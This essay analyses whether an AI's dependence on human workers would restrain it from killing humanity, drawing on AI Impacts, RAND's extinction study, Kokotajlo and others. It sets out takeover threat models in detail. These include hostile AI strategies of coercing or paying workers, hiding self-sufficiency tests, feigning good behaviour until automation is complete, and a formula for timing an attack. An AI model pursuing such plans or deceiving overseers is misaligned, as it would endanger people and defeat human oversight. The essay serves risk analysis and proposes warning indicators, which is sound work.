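Eliezer Yudkowsky, known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to cause human extinction, wrote in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. In its case for restraint, AI Impacts replied that both sides can lose a conflict, and that an AI that killed everyone in today's world would probably doom itself.

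### The argument and the objections to it

The argument has four premises:

1. The AI has long-term goals, so it has to keep running in order to pursue them.
2. Its hardware cannot keep running without human work.
3. It cannot be confident of replacing the workers unless it first tests whether it can do their jobs.
4. People would notice the tests.

If all four are true, an AI that killed everyone early would risk its own future, and it could not run the tests that might reduce that risk without revealing its intentions.

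An AI might not have long-term goals, which would undermine the first premise. AI Impacts accepts this, but replies that such an AI would also have less reason to attack. The usual argument for expecting an attack is that power and resources help with almost any long-term goal. The reply is a good one for an AI that would kill to gain power, but it does not cover an AI with another motive.

The second premise is true today, but a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" means transformative AI) thinks it misses the point of Yudkowsky's scenario. The commenter argues that an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would already have secured its independence. Yudkowsky claims elsewhere in his essay that a sufficiently capable AI could easily become independent of human infrastructure. But killing people and running copper mines are different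 abilities, and the first might well come sooner. The premise therefore matters most for AI systems that are dangerous but not yet all-powerful.

Another reader, commenting on the original post, agrees that an AI would need people for more than zero days, but complains that AI Impacts never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side and so overlooks "obvious partial mitigations". Readers of the LessWrong copy suggest several. The AI might keep a fraction of the population at work, or begin with enough automated industry to give it years to learn the rest. It might also find a simpler way to make computers, such as drawing circuits with electron beams, which requires much simpler machines than ASML's but is far too slow for today's chip companies. It could also power its data centres with fuel and electricity that people no longer used.

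None of these remedies would make an AI self-sufficient, but they would lower the standard it had to meet. It would need to learn to make chips before the existing ones wore out, but it would not need to be able to make them on the day people died. Dependence on people could therefore stop restraining a hostile AI some years before AI systems pass Cotra's test.

AI Impacts replies to this too, arguing that an AI that expected to work everything out afterwards would be staking its future on skills it had never tried. Even perfect robot hands would not be enough, since most people have good hands and still need years to learn a trade. This argument is convincing for the grid, which would probably fail within days or weeks and leave little time for mistakes. It is less convincing for chipmaking, where an AI with a secure power supply could survive years of failed attempts.

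AI Impacts argues that people would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure*, a forum essay that is otherwise far more pessimistic, also argues that other countries would see an ordinary robot industry being built and could attack it before it was finished.

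This assumes that people would be alarmed to see robots run a plant without people. Samsung and TSMC already want robots to maintain their chip plants, and a plant that ran for a year without staff would probably be a commercial success. If an AI's owners had already paid for public tests of this kind, it would not need to run its own in secret.

An AI might also persuade or force skilled workers to help until it had learned their jobs. AI Impacts replies that this would require many people around the world to cooperate, which is much harder to arrange than the cooperation of a small, chosen group. But these people already cooperate without sharing a purpose. A quartz miner in North Carolina does not have to approve of a data centre in Texas, or even know about it. The AI would have to keep the supply chain running and its workers paid, which is much easier than winning over each of them.

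### Attacking early or waiting

Even an AI that expected to do better later might not wait, because waiting has risks of its own. People might discover its plans and shut it down, or a rival AI might take control first. Suppose that the AI cares only about surviving without people. Let E be its chance of doing so if it attacks now, L its chance if it waits T years, and h the yearly risk that someone stops it in the meantime. Waiting is better if:

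(1 − h)ᵀ × L > E

The table assumes that waiting ten years would raise the AI's chance to 90%. The figures are invented to show how the balance shifts.

| Chance of surviving if it attacks now | Yearly risk above which attacking now is better |
|---|---|
| 1% | 36% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 6% |
| 80% | 1% |

A hostile AI that could not keep the grid running without people would have a close to zero chance of a successful attack, so it would do better to wait, even if people were quite likely to catch it. Once robots could do most of the work, a small risk of discovery would be enough to make an early attack attractive. Efforts to find and shut down hostile AI systems are therefore safest while those systems still depend heavily on people.

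The calculation also assumes that the AI judges its chances correctly. An AI that wrongly believed it could run the power stations would not hold back. One commenter imagines a successor to ChaosGPT, a 2023 chatbot experiment whose creator told it to destroy humanity, seizing computers, communications and power without thinking through the consequences. When it later needs maintenance, nobody is available to do it. The commenter compares this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war, and points out that a much less capable AI might cause such a disaster than could carry out a deliberate takeover.

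### RAND's study of extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They then looked for counterexamples in three areas.

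The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even a war that used every existing warhead would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. The team could not rule out extinction through engineered diseases, but the AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could be enough for the species to recover. In the third scenario, the planet is deliberately heated with greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide. The team considered this a true extinction threat and a possible counterexample to its hypothesis, though it was unclear what part AI would play.

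According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report, an AI would need four things in any of these scenarios:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- the ability to connect with key systems that control physical equipment
- the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection

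Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need all four to cause human extinction, which would be very hard but not impossible. Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people greatly value its benefits. He favours fewer nuclear weapons, better disease surveillance and more research on AI safety.

AI Impacts treats dependence on people as a reason for an AI not to attack. Under the third requirement, dependence would also limit the damage in RAND's disease scenario if the AI attacked anyway. RAND expects that, as people died, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The AI would then be unable to pursue the survivors.

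Critics who study existential risk replied that RAND had asked the wrong question, because those who seize power rarely kill everyone they want to rule. In May 1940, for example, the Netherlands, a country of nearly nine million people, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 in Rotterdam. The critics argue that an AI already in control could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. They also see no reason for a very capable AI to limit itself to the three methods RAND considered.

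The Dutch example shows only that a population may give in after few deaths, not that an AI could get into the position of the German army, which already had soldiers in the country. The point about time is stronger. RAND's third requirement would still apply, since even an AI that ruled the world could not remove its last maintenance workers until it could do without them. But it could have people build and test their own replacements openly. The fourth premise of the AI Impacts argument would then no longer offer any protection, because nobody who noticed the tests could stop them.

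### Control without extinction

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three outcomes that people discussing AI risk often treat as one. The first is extinction, and the second is a collapse that permanently destroys humanity's ability to restore a viable civilisation. The third is permanent disempowerment, in which people may remain alive and even prosperous but lose all meaningful influence over the long-term future and any realistic way to regain it.

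An AI's need for human work discourages some of these outcomes much more than others. The table also includes the deaths of most people, an outcome between control and extinction.

| Outcome | How far the AI's need for human work discourages it |
|---|---|
| Extinction | Strongly, until the AI expects to manage with nobody |
| Permanent collapse | Strongly, while the AI needs the industries that would collapse |
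| Deaths of most people | Less and less as the required workforce shrinks |
| Permanent disempowerment | Only as far as workers can refuse to cooperate |

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, has described how AI might take control before humans go extinct. According to MIT Sloan, he said that AI "may keep us around for a while to keep the power stations running", but perhaps not after that.

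A model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) can show what "for a while" might mean. It gives humanity a yearly risk of extinction, m, after an AI takeover. If m is constant, the chance that people survive for t years is:

M(t) = e^(−m × t)

Suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of an AI wiping out humanity is 0.1% a year for the first 30 years, while its machines need human workers, and 5% a year after that. Humanity would have a 97% chance of surviving the first 30 years but only a 3% chance of surviving the full century. An AI might have no wish to harm people it no longer needed. The example shows only that decades of safety while an AI depended on people would be weak evidence that they would be safe afterwards.

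Many people might maintain a hostile AI's machines willingly, and others might do it for pay. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* notes that great numbers of people already work on building data centres, expanding chip production and mining rare earths, and asks why a superintelligent AI would want to get rid of them. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists payment and promises among the ways a hostile AI could obtain human labour. He adds that automated factories, vehicles and power grids would be much easier for it to control than ones that need workers.

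A hostile AI could also threaten the people it depends on, and their own dependence on AI would make the threats more effective. Sienicki and Sienicki list this dependence as one reason a simple off switch may not be enough. If AI systems ran hospitals, payments and food deliveries, workers who cut the power to a data centre would also be hurting their own families.

The workers would still have some leverage because they could strike. But a strike would work only if they knew they were serving a hostile AI and enough of them stopped work at the same time. AI Impacts argues that workers would be hard for an AI to persuade because they are spread around the world, but that also makes them hard to organise.

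An AI might even prefer trading with people to stealing from them. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, greedy AI that chooses between the two when no government can enforce the rules, and argues that catastrophe is not inevitable even if the AI is stronger than humanity. Trade lets the AI keep obtaining what people produce, instead of only taking what they have now. But this reason for trading weakens as machines become able to produce the same things themselves.

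### Why the number of workers matters

Cotra pointed out in her conversation with Lee that the fewer workers AI systems need, the easier it would be to coerce or recruit enough of them. If AI systems needed 40 million workers, they would need the cooperation of one person in 200 worldwide. If they needed only 1,000, they would need one in eight million, and almost any cause can attract that many supporters. Workers with rare skills would have more leverage. If only 5,000 people could do those 1,000 jobs, the AI systems would need one in five of them. AI instructions through an earpiece would reduce that leverage by letting almost anyone do the work.

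An AI that relied on 1,000 workers, and could also feed and house them, would have no practical reason to protect the other eight billion people. Its dependence on people could therefore still deter it from causing complete extinction but do little to deter it from mass killing.

### When people build the replacement themselves

Dependence could also disappear without a hostile plan, because companies and governments have their own reasons to automate. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project, described one such path to Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025. The owners of superintelligent AI would first pay millions of people to build factories in special economic zones, with AI coaching unskilled workers through their phones. The owners would also buy car plants and convert them to make robots for factories, mines and building sites. Those robots would build more factories, and people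 would do less and less of the work.

Profit would drive much of this, and military rivalry would add pressure. Kokotajlo expects the United States and China each to fear that the other will automate first and gain the power to win wars. He thinks the default result is an AI takeover, and gives humanity roughly a 25–30% chance of the better future he hopes for.

On this path, ordinary business activity would make the third and fourth premises false. Every automated mine and chip plant would show whether AI could do the work, and the results would appear in the company's accounts. An AI with hostile goals would only have to be useful and wait. It would cooperate for as long as it benefited, and at each step it would check whether it was self-sufficient enough to stop. A reader made this point in a comment on *One does not simply replace the humans*, a forum essay which argues that AI systems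 would gain more from cooperation than conflict. Good behaviour from an AI that needs people is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave if it didn't need them.

Companies might not automate fully, though, if they find it cheaper to keep people for the last few per cent of a job, as Lee expects. A company also has no reason to make its own bearings if it can buy them cheaply. Governments might go further, since many want supply chains that a rival cannot cut off, but a country that could manage without foreign suppliers might still need its own workers. A hostile AI might therefore have to automate the last few per cent itself, where people could see it happening and with no good commercial excuse.

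People could stop doing the work and still own the machines, choose their goals and have the legal right to switch them off, so *The Economics of p(doom)* seems to go too far in claiming that full automation of production or research requires an AI takeover. But those rights would then depend entirely on the machines obeying and the laws being upheld, because workers would no longer be able to withhold repairs.

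### An AI that does not care whether it survives

The arguments so far assume that the AI wants to continue existing. AI Impacts acknowledges that some people kill others and then themselves, and that an AI might do the same, though it finds this less worrying than an AI that kills to gain power. *One does not simply replace the humans* treats such an AI as the worst case, because the need for electricity and spare parts would not deter it.

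An AI might be indifferent to its survival for reasons that do not involve hatred or despair. It might have a goal that it could complete within a week, a person might have given it a destructive instruction, or it might expect other AI systems to carry on its work. A lack of interest in self-preservation would therefore not make an AI safe.

Dependence would still limit such an AI. If it brought down the society that ran its power stations, it would probably stop working before it could reach isolated survivors. RAND therefore counts survival without maintainers among its four requirements. The forum essay adds that the AI would no longer be running to check whether it had succeeded. But this protects only humanity as a whole, since billions of people could die before the power failed. RAND also warns that the survivors of such a disaster would be much more vulnerable to the next one.

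### What would weaken the restraint

In late 2026, an AI that wanted to survive would have a strong reason not to kill everyone, because without people it could not maintain the grid, let alone make chips. This dependence gives little protection against an AI that takes control and keeps the workers, and none against one that does not care what happens to it. Even the protection against extinction could be gone within about ten years if Cotra's forecast is right, though it will probably last for decades if Lee's is.

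*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), a study of interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, found that people who disagree about extinction from AI differ mostly in their forecasts and their views of what causes what. New evidence could therefore change some minds. Several developments would show that dependence on people was becoming a weaker restraint on a hostile AI.

| Observable change | What it would weaken |
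|---|---|
| Robots keep one another and a power grid running for months through ordinary faults | The immediate penalty for killing the people who do this work |
| A chip plant recovers from serious breakdowns with no staff on site or on call | The AI's doubt about whether it could do the work |
| Data centres have their own power supply and years of spare parts | The need to replace human workers quickly |
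| A few thousand people do all the remaining essential work | The workers' power to refuse |
| Engineers build compact machines that copy themselves from common materials | The need for a worldwide supply chain |

These changes would matter whether or not any AI was hostile. Cotra suggests in Planned Obsolescence that people could also watch for an AI trying to make itself more self-sufficient. Such attempts would be a more direct warning, but they might be hard to tell apart from work the AI's owners had asked it to do.

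Testing whether AI could run its whole supply chain by letting it try is risky, because success would also give the AI new confidence that it could manage without people. AI Impacts calls asking an AI to show that it can recreate itself "obviously dangerous". Researchers could instead learn much of the same thing by counting the people still needed.
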